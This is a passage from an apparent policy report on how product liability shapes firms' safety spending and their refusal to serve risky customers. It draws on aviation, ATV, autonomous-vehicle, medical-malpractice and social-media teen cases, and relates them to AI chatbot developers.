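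The 18-year limit came from bargaining. According to AIN, sponsors had moved from 12 years to 15 when a hostile senator asked for 18, saying he was "coming down from infinity". The sponsors argued that a serious design flaw would appear within that time. Beech had studied 203 crashes and found that federal investigators blamed none of them on a defect, yet the claims cost the company an average of $530,000 each to defend.

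Beech's own V-tail Bonanza is the counterexample. Tarry and Truitt report that about 250 of these planes broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. A version with an ordinary tail broke up less than a twentieth as often. Government investigators recommended a redesign in the 1950s, when an internal study put the extra cost of an ordinary tail at about $1,000 per plane. Beech didn't fix the tail until the 1980s, after it lost a suit over the 1979 crash of a plane built in 1956. The plane was 23 years old when it crashed, so the 1994 law would have blocked the suit unless the family could prove that one of the exceptions applied.

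The law also reduced makers' expected liability costs much less for new planes than for old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new plane costs its maker $2,000 a year in liability for 40 years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, those costs are worth about $23,800 on the day of sale, and the 18-year limit removes only about $5,100 of them. The maker would therefore have little reason to cut its prices.

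Production recovered, with shipments tripling to 2,816 by 2000. Cessna reopened its piston lines in 1996, and one large maker told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. GAO's six experts rated the law as the most important cause of the recovery, but two of them came from associations that had lobbied for it. The experts also credited a strong economy and schemes that let companies buy shares in business jets. State and local governments also offered Cessna free land, tax relief and $20 million in cash.

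Unison Industries, which makes ignition systems, gave clearer evidence about its own decision. It had shelved an electronic ignition because a better product might lead lawyers to attack its old one. After 1994 it spent $3 million developing the new system, and it told Congress that it would not have done so without the law. Unison had an interest in praising the law, but it did invest in a product it had shelved.

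Critics say manufacturers broke their promises. The magazine Aviation Consumer reports that Cessna had forecast 2,000 piston planes a year but built fewer than 900 in 1999. The average price of a new piston plane rose 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Part of the legal burden also shifted to others. Insurance rates tripled for some repair shops and plane rental firms, according to Rodriguez. *General Aviation Safety Problems*, by Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, adds that federal law doesn't require pilots or mechanics to carry liability insurance, so many of them couldn't pay a court judgment.

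The private market never returned to its old size. In 2025 the manufacturers' association, GAMA, counted 854 business jets and 1,782 piston airplanes, down from about 14,000 piston airplanes in 1978, even though its count now includes foreign makers. *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries* (Shay, 2026) reports that only 191 of the piston planes were the 172S, Cessna's best-known model. *Business Jets, Turboprops Lift Q2 GA Shipments* (Ryan, 2026) reports that piston deliveries fell again in the first half of 2026 while the industry's total sales rose. The law helped bring Cessna back to private buyers, but the industry kept moving towards business aircraft even without the old liability.

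Some makers instead set conditions on how people may use their planes. FLYING's *Manufacturer Mandates* describes companies that require certain pilot training and maintenance to prevent accidents and reduce the risk of successful claims. Similarly, an AI developer could keep risky users but restrict what they can do.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

A change in liability usually affects both makers and users, so researchers can't tell whose behaviour changed the number of accidents. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, avoided this problem by studying the 1994 law, which removed makers' liability for planes they had designed and sold at least 18 years earlier. The makers could no longer change those planes, so any sudden change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

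In a working paper with the same title, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) matched a sample of 20,000 planes from the US registry to accident records from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the law, allowing for each plane's model, year of manufacture and age. Planes whose manufacturers were no longer liable became about 11 percent less likely to have an accident in a given year.

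They then used only the years after 1994, when more planes turned 18 each year, and found a fall of almost the same size. When they treated 1987 as the year Congress passed the law, they found no fall. A narrower comparison, of planes aged 17 and 19, suggested a fall of about 15 percent but was too imprecise to rule out chance. The published article's estimate is roughly 13.6 percent fewer accidents, the figure Tabarrok gives in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

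Pilots seem to have become more careful. Helland and Tabarrok found that the share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent and that night flying, which is more dangerous and was already uncommon, fell by two-thirds. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Helland and Tabarrok estimated in the working paper that the law prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year.

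This effect of liability has been measured and well tested, but it concerns how careful users are, not which customers sellers choose. Some of the gain came from people flying less, which is a loss to them. The study also can't show whether makers will design new planes less carefully now that their liability ends after 18 years.

The result depends on users who understand the danger and can reduce it. Pilots choose when to fly, in what weather and who maintains the plane, and their main association supported the law even though its members lost a right to sue. Removing liability for chatbots would probably do much less to make a distressed fifteen-year-old more careful.

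### Age limits on all-terrain vehicles

All-terrain vehicles (ATVs) are open motor vehicles that the rider straddles like a motorcycle. Early models had three wheels and tipped over easily. In December 1987 the US government sued the main distributors, including Honda and Yamaha, on behalf of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator. The companies settled in 1988 through ten-year consent decrees, which are court orders that both sides accept.

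The distributors stopped selling three-wheeled models and offered free training. They also agreed to try to stop dealers from selling machines with engines above 90 cubic centimetres for use by children under 16. Smaller models stayed on sale for younger riders, so the decrees combined an age limit with a restricted version. Injured riders were also suing the makers, which may have made the companies more willing to settle, but the age limits came from a regulator's case.

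The Commission estimates that ATV injuries needing emergency hospital treatment fell by 56 percent among children under 16 between 1986 and 1997, from roughly 48,000 to roughly 21,000. Among older riders, they fell by about 45 percent, from roughly 58,000 to 32,000. If children's injuries had fallen only as fast as older riders', there would have been about 26,000 in 1997, so the age limits may have prevented around 5,000 injuries a year. This is a rough comparison, not a controlled study. ATV sales also fell sharply in the late 1980s, and the end of three-wheeled models protected riders of every age.

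The limits kept few children off large ATVs, because a parent could buy one and let a child ride it. The great majority of injured children in the Commission's surveys had been riding adult-sized ATVs, on which their risk was about twice as high as on smaller ones. When ATVs became popular again, children's injuries rose to about 45,000 in 2004. In 2010 GAO reported that seven of ten dealers were willing to sell an adult-sized ATV for a child to its investigators, who had posed as buyers.

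Withdrawing a product made for children can put them at greater risk if they use the adult version instead. In 2009 a new federal limit on lead in children's products covered metal parts of youth ATVs, and makers and dealers stopped selling those models. The Consumer Product Safety Commission soon suspended enforcement, partly because it feared that children would ride adult ATVs, and Congress exempted the vehicles in 2011. The withdrawal was a response to the lead limit rather than to liability, but an age gate on an AI service carries the same danger if minors can evade it.

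### Selling driver assistance and running robotaxis

Car companies can sell automated driving to private owners or run the cars themselves. The choice affects who can share the blame for a crash and how much the company controls.

| Arrangement | Who watches the road | Who may share the blame with the company | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance sold to owners, such as Tesla's Autopilot | The owner | The owner, often for most of the harm | The software |
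| Limited self-driving sold to owners, such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | The car, until it asks the owner to take over | An owner who ignores the request | The software and the conditions in which it works |
| A robotaxi fleet, such as Waymo's | The car | Mainly other road users | The software, routes and maintenance, and whether the cars run at all |

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims.

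In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal and had meanwhile settled other suits over Autopilot crashes.

Tesla avoided $86 million in compensation because the driver shared the blame. If a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel had caused the same crash, its operator could have owed the whole $129 million. This difference gives companies a reason to sell to private owners and leave them responsible, but a fleet operator can prevent more crashes because it chooses the streets and services the cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those expected from human drivers, and reported 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo had an interest in the result and the number of injury claims was very small, but the study suggests that full responsibility for a few crashes can cost less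 than shared responsibility for many more.

Tesla did not leave the private market after the verdict. In January 2026 it stopped including Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada and promoted a subscription to a more capable system that drivers must still supervise. The verdict may have played a part, but there are at least two other good explanations. In December 2025 a California judge had ruled, in a case brought by the state's motor vehicle department, that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot was misleading, and subscriptions bring in regular income.

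General Motors moved in the opposite direction, from running a fleet to serving private owners. In October 2023, another driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld information about the crash, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

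Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. It moved the technical work to driver assistance for the cars it sells. The settlement was about a thousandth of what GM had spent, so the payment itself can't explain the decision, though lost permits and lost trust may have contributed.

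Some carmakers accept liability in narrow conditions. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes that happened while its Drive Pilot system was driving. In the United States, the system could drive only in heavy traffic on approved motorways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses caused by its automated parking in China. These limits reduced each company's risk without excluding any class of buyer, but they also gave customers less for their money. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, which press reports attributed to weak demand and high costs rather than liability claims.

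Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026, so the prospect of full liability had not kept the largest American operator from serving the public. Its treatment of teenagers also suggests that liability doesn't always determine age limits. In July 2025 it began letting people aged 14 to 17 ride alone in Phoenix, using accounts linked to a parent's. It did not offer this in California, where injured passengers can sue, as they can in Arizona, but state rules barred driverless services from carrying unaccompanied minors.

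## Industry data, surveys and experiments on safety spending and refusal to serve

Aircraft and car makers faced lawsuits, regulators and falling demand at the same time, so it is hard to tell from them how a typical company responds to liability. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) instead compared large American manufacturers in many industries during the mid-1980s. They related what each company paid for product liability insurance to its R&D intensity, the share of sales spent on research and development.

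At the average level of liability cost, liability raised R&D intensity by an estimated 15 percent, enough to move a company from spending 2 percent of its sales on research to spending 2.3 percent. The effect was positive when liability costs were low or moderate and negative when they were very high. It was larger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which fits the growth of design-defect claims.

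A curve of this shape has two turning points, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends R percent of its sales on research when liability costs it x percent of sales, and that

R = 2 + 0.6x − 0.1x²

Research peaks at 2.9 percent of sales when x is 3. Further increases in liability reduce research, but the company still does more than it would with no liability until x reaches 6. "Too much liability" could therefore mean x above 3 or x above 6.

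Part of the link may also come from research increasing liability. Viscusi reported for the Cato Institute that industries with rapid technological change or many patents have high liability costs relative to sales, and that industries whose firms launch nothing new have lower costs for bodily injury. He interprets this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, but concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. Companies that had already dropped their most dangerous products would also have low liability in the data, so the data understate the withdrawal of products.

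Research spending is an imperfect measure of safety too. In *Overview and Perspectives*, Jones and Hunziker (1994) report that a general aviation engineer told them that producing documents for lawsuits sometimes took up 20 percent of engineering staff time. If a company books that time as research, its research spending rises without making anything safer.

### How safety research can rise while supply falls

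The risk of being sued can lead a developer to spend more on safety and still stop serving some users, because it weighs safety research against the savings across all its users but decides whether to serve a group based on that group's margin. Suppose a developer earns $20 a year on each of 10 million adults and 1 million minors, and courts begin to award damages that cost it $1 a year per adult and $50 per minor. A better system for detecting distress would cost $4 million a year and halve the damages for both groups. It would save $5 million a year on adults alone, so the developer builds it. Each minor would still cost $25 a year in damages, more than the developer earns from them, so it stops serving all 1 million minors even as its safety research spending rises from nothing to $4 million a year.

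Legal costs can lead a company to drop a small product even when it wins in court. According to Viscusi, the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four suits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. That was almost 14 percent of the device's annual sales of $11 million, and Searle discontinued it. Viscusi cites this as an example of liability discouraging innovation. But in 1988 a federal jury in Minnesota awarded $8.75 million to a woman who said the Copper-7 had made her infertile, so the withdrawal may also have protected some users from injury.

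Hersch and Viscusi studied 29 product liability suits and found that a company's share price fell relative to those of similar firms after an award, and also after newspapers reported a pending suit. Owners therefore have reason to react before any verdict. The price drop reflects both expected legal costs and expected damage to the company's reputation, so it doesn't measure the loss from liability alone.

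### Malpractice caps and medical device patents

Liability can also affect inventors through their customers, and this is mostly how it would affect a developer that sells only to businesses. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied state laws that cap what injured patients can recover for pain and suffering. They argue that federal medical device law largely insulated manufacturers from these changes, so the caps mattered mainly by changing what doctors wanted to buy.

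In their model, a device is worth b − rH to a doctor, where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the risk of a bad outcome and H is the liability cost the doctor expects if the outcome is bad. A cap lowers H, which can reverse a doctor's choice, as the invented figures below show.

| Device | Benefit (b) | Risk (r) | Value before the cap (H = 0.5) | Value after the cap (H = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
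| Standard | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Safer but slightly less effective | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| More effective but riskier | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

Before the cap, the doctor buys the safer device and rejects the riskier one, and afterwards she does the opposite. An inventor can charge at most the difference in value between the new device and the standard one, so inventors develop the kind of device the doctor prefers. Galasso and Luo show that if the standard treatment is risky enough, a cap reduces invention overall, because so many new devices sell mainly as protection against lawsuits.

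In the working-paper version, Galasso and Luo (2016) compared patents across states from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or repealed caps on damages. Inventors in states with a cap applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents, or four fewer a year in a state that would otherwise have had 28. Most of the drop came after five years. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so a general slump in invention is unlikely to explain the drop. It was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry. The numbers of patents that later inventors cited most and least did not fall.

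Galasso and Luo argue that a cap in the inventor's home state matters, even though devices sell across the whole country, because many device inventors are practising doctors, who invent in response to the risks they face at work. The result is therefore less useful for predicting what a developer of a general-purpose model would do if one state changed its law. But it supports the idea, also found in Tsoy's model, that customers who pay for accidents will pay for safety too.

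Other researchers have linked the same kind of law to fewer deaths. Rubin and Shepherd, whose work Viscusi cites, found that states that capped damages for pain and suffering, or reformed product liability, had fewer accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles. They estimated the difference at 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000. Both findings could be right if caps discourage protective inventions but keep doctors and useful products available. Testing that would require data on which patients doctors turned away, which neither study had.

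### What manufacturers said

Researchers can ask companies directly about products they dropped. In an early survey, reported in *Products Liability* (1970), staff of the National Commission on Product Safety questioned makers of household goods. They found no case in which a court decision had led directly to a new design or warning, but they also heard of only one manufacturer that had kept using a design after a court found it defective. Presumably the others had changed their designs before the verdict or for other reasons. The staff said the replies were often disappointing, and strict liability was then only a few years old.

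The best-known surveys come from the Conference Board, a business research group, which questioned corporate risk managers in 1987 and chief executives in 1988. Jones and Hunziker describe the results as opposite, with the risk managers reporting little effect on their businesses and the executives reporting a large one.

Each side in Congress cited the survey that supported its position. In the Congressional Record's *Commonsense Product Liability and Legal Reform Act* (1995), Senator Ernest Hollings, who opposed limits on liability, cites the survey of 232 risk managers. He told the Senate that more than two-thirds of their companies had made products safer in response to liability, and that liability accounted for under 1 percent of the cost of doing business. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Product Liability Fairness Act* (1995), a report in favour of limits, relies on the survey of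 chief executives.

| What the executives' companies did | Because of liability already experienced | Because of liability they anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped product lines | 36% | 11% |
| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |
| Stopped some product research | 21% | 4% |
| Laid off workers | 15% | 1% |
| Moved production abroad | 4% | 1% |

Companies were about three times as likely to drop a product or cancel a launch over liability they had experienced as over liability they expected. If AI developers behave the same way, those that have already been sued will restrict their services well before the others do.

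The committee's tables list only harmful effects, so a company that dropped one product and redesigned three would count only as having dropped one. They also don't distinguish useful products from ones that deserved to be dropped. The committee says the Conference Board surveyed more than 2,000 chief executives, while Jones and Hunziker put the number at 500. If 2,000 executives received the questionnaire and 500 returned it, those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

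Other figures suggest that the rates the executives reported were higher than those for manufacturers in general. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that favours limits on liability, reports that at least 13.5 percent of machinery companies dropped products and at least 11.5 percent decided against new ones because of liability and the cost of avoiding it. The machinery industry was among those that complained most, and its trade association told Congress that members spent seven times as much on liability as on research. Yet machinery companies reported dropping products at well under half the executives' rate.

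The two Conference Board surveys are easier to reconcile. Risk managers buy insurance and handle claims, so they see the average cost of liability, which can be less than 1 percent even if the cost is ruinous for a few products. Riddell, one of the last two American makers of football helmets, said that liability made up half the cost of a helmet. Rawlings left the football helmet business in 1988, the eighteenth maker to do so. Some of the eighteen may have left for ordinary commercial reasons, but nearly everyone who buys a football helmet expects to be hit, so helmet makers had few safer customers to sell to instead.

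Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI developers or their lawyers on how the risk of being sued affects safety spending or refusal to serve users. The answers to any such survey should be read with caution, because developers have a stake in whether Congress passes the AI LEAD Act and may describe their plans in ways that serve that interest.

### Doctors who avoided patients

Doctors choose whom to treat, so surveys of them give more direct evidence about refusal to serve. In 2003 Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many malpractice suits, including obstetrics, neurosurgery and emergency medicine. Pew Charitable Trusts, which funded the study, announced their article and one other in *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005).

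Some 93 percent of the doctors said they practised defensive medicine, meaning they changed their care to avoid being sued. Mostly they did more, such as ordering scans that patients didn't need. But 42 percent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, by giving up procedures prone to complications, such as trauma surgery, or by avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue. Doctors who doubted that their insurance would cover them were more likely to practise defensive medicine.

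The researchers deliberately chose a bad time for doctors' insurance. *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* explains that several insurers had just left Pennsylvania and the others had raised their premiums steeply. Doctors were also campaigning for caps on damages, and a doctor who said that lawsuits were driving patients away helped that campaign.

*Changes in Physician Supply and Scope of Practice during a Malpractice Crisis* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) later checked such claims against state insurance records for 1993 to 2002. The share of high-risk specialists who gave up risky procedures was small, and about the same during the crisis as before it. The number of obstetricians fell by 8 percent in three years, but there was no general exodus. The records show which procedures a doctor had insured, so they would miss a surgeon who kept operating but declined the most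 difficult patients. Even so, the gap between the reported 42 percent and the barely visible change in the records is a strong reason to discount what people say about withdrawing.

In the other article in Pew's announcement, Kessler and colleagues found that three years after limiting malpractice awards, states had about 3 percent more doctors than they would otherwise have had.

Doctors and chatbot developers also have different incentives. An American doctor can usually bill for an unnecessary scan but loses a fee by turning a patient away, so defensive doctors mostly provide extra care. A developer pays for extra safety work itself and loses little when it refuses a free user. Avoidance could therefore be more common among developers than it was among Pennsylvania's surgeons.

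### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, experimenters can change only the liability rule. In Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), volunteers chose how much to spend on care, which lowered the chance of a costly accident. Under strict liability, they took too much care at first and too little later. Under negligence, they stayed much closer to the efficient level, perhaps because the legal standard gave them a fixed target.

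In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova et al., 2014), participants acted as firms that could invest to make a disaster less likely. Strict liability and negligence raised investment equally compared with no liability. But participants invested far more than theory predicted without liability, so liability added much less than expected. Investment didn't depend on whether a firm could afford to compensate its victims in full. Theory had predicted this for the experiment's design, so the result doesn't refute Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms.

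Liability mattered more in the largest of these experiments, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), in which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran markets with 936 participants. Each seller knew whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, as a mechanic does, but the customer didn't. Some markets had a liability rule that barred sellers from giving the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one. This rule greatly increased the gains from trade. Letting customers check which treatment they had received or letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices but didn't solve the problem. Chatbot users resemble these customers because they often can't tell whether a medical answer was the one they needed.

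None of these experiments tests whether a firm would turn people away. In the treatment market, every customer was equally likely to need the expensive treatment, so sellers had no riskier group to exclude. Liability also worked automatically, without lawyers, delay or mistaken verdicts. Volunteers playing firms couldn't move to another line of business, as a real firm can. Companies may also be less generous than the volunteers Angelova and colleagues studied, because companies answer to shareholders. An experiment that gave sellers a safe group and a risky group, and let them refuse either, would be cheap to run and much closer to the decisions AI developers face.

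### How mock jurors assign blame when AI is involved

How much a developer expects to pay in lawsuits depends partly on how jurors will view AI. Researchers study this by giving people written cases and asking who should be liable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not give doctors similar protection.

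Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with more than 1,300 adults in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. About 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73 percent when an AI had spotted the bleed and 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. A hospital that buys such a system also gets a record of every warning its doctors ignored, which could make some business customers wary of AI even if its developer never raised its price.

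Studies of automated cars seem to conflict on whether people judge the machine more harshly than a human driver. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control and a pedestrian died. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, ran three experiments with 5,028 participants on crashes that were not the automated car's fault. Participants still held its maker more liable than they held a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position. They also found it easier to imagine the automated car avoiding the crash.

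Both patterns make sense if jurors are lenient toward a machine when there is a careless human to blame and harsh when there isn't. The Miami jury that assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility behaved like Awad and colleagues' participants, but it also awarded punitive damages, which nobody could have predicted from the share of blame. When someone uses a chatbot alone at night, there is no equivalent of the careless driver, so jurors may treat its maker more like the makers in De Freitas and colleagues' study, unless they blame the user or the parents.

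Mock jurors read a short account and decide alone with nothing at stake, while real jurors hear days of evidence and then have to persuade one another. Most claims also settle before trial, for an amount that lawyers negotiate. The experiments are still relevant to settlements, because lawyers bargain based on what they expect a jury to do. If a family's chance of winning a $5 million claim rose from 56 to 73 percent, the expected award would rise from $2.8 million to $3.65 million, and a developer would have to offer more to avoid a trial. Mock-juror studies can't measure how much extra a company will pay to keep its internal documents out of court.

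### Where the evidence agrees and where it conflicts

Industry data, the risk managers' answers and the laboratory results all suggest that people put more effort into safety when liability is moderate, but they differ on how much liability adds. John Graham's five case studies of car safety, which the Senate Commerce Committee cites, found little evidence that the improvements had required the threat of lawsuits. Angelova and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because volunteers invested in safety even when they were not liable. But Graham's finding may not apply to chatbots, because cars, unlike chatbots, were already heavily regulated.

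The evidence conflicts more sharply on whether sellers withdraw, and here records of what they did are more reliable than what they said. Most medical specialists in Pennsylvania kept practising. Device makers facing mass suits only paused their launches, but suppliers of implant materials did leave, giving up sales that hardly mattered to them.

Liability raised research by 15 percent on average, although a fifth of chief executives said that it had made them stop some research. These findings are compatible. If 21 percent of companies cut their research by 30 percent and the others increased theirs by 27 percent, the average would still rise by 15 percent. Similarly, an AI developer could spend more on safety for most of its users while cutting off a smaller group, and an industry-wide average would not show it.

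## Court cases and settlements over teenagers on social media

The lawsuits against social media companies concern teenagers, so they give a closer view of how companies treat one group of customers. Thousands of young people, parents and school districts have sued Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), YouTube, TikTok and Snap (the maker of Snapchat). Most state governments have also sued Meta. Between March and August 2026, Meta faced two jury verdicts and agreed to a settlement of up to $17.1 billion.

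### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

For years the companies' main defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching other users' videos about starving themselves, her family can't sue Instagram for leaving the videos up, because deciding what to leave up is part of publishing.

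Plaintiffs got around this by suing over features the companies had built themselves. The leading case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), followed a car crash that killed three young men in Wisconsin. Parents of two of the men sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They said many users expected a reward in the app for passing 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

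Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases in Oakland, California, applied this reasoning feature by feature in November 2023. She allowed design claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls, face-altering filters and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time. She held that Section 230 barred design claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because a company could impose those only by showing teenagers less of what other people had posted. She also allowed claims that the companies had failed to warn of known risks.

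In the parallel state cases in Los Angeles, another judge rejected strict product liability claims but allowed negligence claims. State attorneys general could also sue over Meta's assurances about safety, which came from the company rather than its users.

Section 230 probably protects chatbot developers less than social media companies, because their own systems generate the text. The distinction between content and design still matters for chatbot developers, as it did in *Garcia*.

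### Two verdicts in March 2026

The first individual injury case to reach a jury was that of a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. She testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her (Fortune, 2026).

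That standard helped her, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. Meta has long argued that nobody can prove causation when teenagers use several apps.

In a suit over Meta's and YouTube's failure to warn of the risks of using their platforms, a jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70 percent of the compensation and $2.1 million of the punitive damages, for a total of $4.2 million, and YouTube owed the other $900,000 in punitive damages, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial, according to Sunil's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*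 (2026).

An award of $4.2 million is trivial to Meta, but three thousand such awards would total $12.6 billion. That is a high estimate of what the pending suits could cost, because many plaintiffs will lose and most of the others will probably settle for less.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe had found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. The total was about 90 times what Meta owed K.G.M. The state didn't have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, puts the state's total at roughly $942 million.

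The New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to improve its age checks in the state and ask for proof of age from users it knows or estimates to be under 13, according to PBS. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the state had also won a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors.

In April, Meta had threatened to pull its apps out of New Mexico over the changes Torrez was pursuing. The threat was surely partly bargaining, but it also fits the economic models, in which a seller weighs the fixed cost of a safety measure against the size of the market. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the cost of a system built only for that state would be spread over few users.

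### What Meta agreed to in August

The case brought by the other states went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, after Gonzalez Rogers refused in June to decide it in Meta's favour without a trial. Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the parties asked the court to make the settlement an enforceable order, and the judge did so.

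Reported totals for Meta's settlements range from $17 billion to $18 billion because they include different payments. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, Meta guaranteed about $11.7 billion over ten years and would owe about $5 billion more if rivals adopted comparable commitments. A further $459.3 million settles an older privacy case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data, bringing the total to about $17.1 billion. Meta's own figure of $18 billion also includes a separate settlement with Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

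The main limits apply to users aged 13 to 17, and only a parent can lift them. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes how these limits would tighten.

| Term | If Meta acts alone | If rivals accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit across Facebook and Instagram | 2 hours | 1 hour |
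| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments over ten years, without the privacy case | $11.7 billion | $16.7 billion |

Daily Journal describes the night-time block differently, saying the longer hours start after five years. Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised.

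The limits only work if Meta knows who is a teenager, so the settlement requires age assurance, the term for any method of establishing a user's age. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), within a year Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set standard of accuracy. Its system must match the best one on the market, or Meta must hire an outside supplier. A third party will test the system every year.

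IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the accuracy standard's count of false positives leaves out users who evade the method, for instance by fooling a face scan. Meta could therefore meet its target while missing some of the teenagers who try hardest to avoid the limits, and they may well be the heaviest users. New York's rules, by contrast, require platforms to detect such evasion with 98 percent accuracy.

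The settlement also removes a legal obstacle to finding younger children. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so a company that gathers data to detect these children risks breaking the law. According to ComplexDiscovery, the states gave up specified claims over the data Meta needs to detect them.

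An independent auditor approved by both Meta and a committee of attorneys general will check compliance for five years. The auditor can examine internal documents and raw data and report concerns directly to the states. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to fix it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The full reports are confidential, but summaries will be public.

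EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, points out that much of this overlaps with state laws and with the Teen Accounts that Meta introduced in 2024, which already limited messages and muted notifications at night. The main change for those features is that a court can now enforce them.

### The cost of restricting teenagers alone

The settlement treats Snap, TikTok and YouTube as "core industry members". The stricter limits and the extra $5 billion depend on those companies taking on similar obligations. Bansal and Hendrix describe three ways this can happen. The companies can sign similar settlements, state or federal law can impose equivalent duties on them, or they can comply voluntarily and let someone verify it.

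Under another condition, Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok would each have to pay the states about $5.3 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). ComplexDiscovery reports a separate payment condition for core members whose annual profits exceed $10 billion. That would explain why Meta's open letter urging rivals to join was addressed to YouTube and TikTok but not to Snap, which has a history of annual losses.

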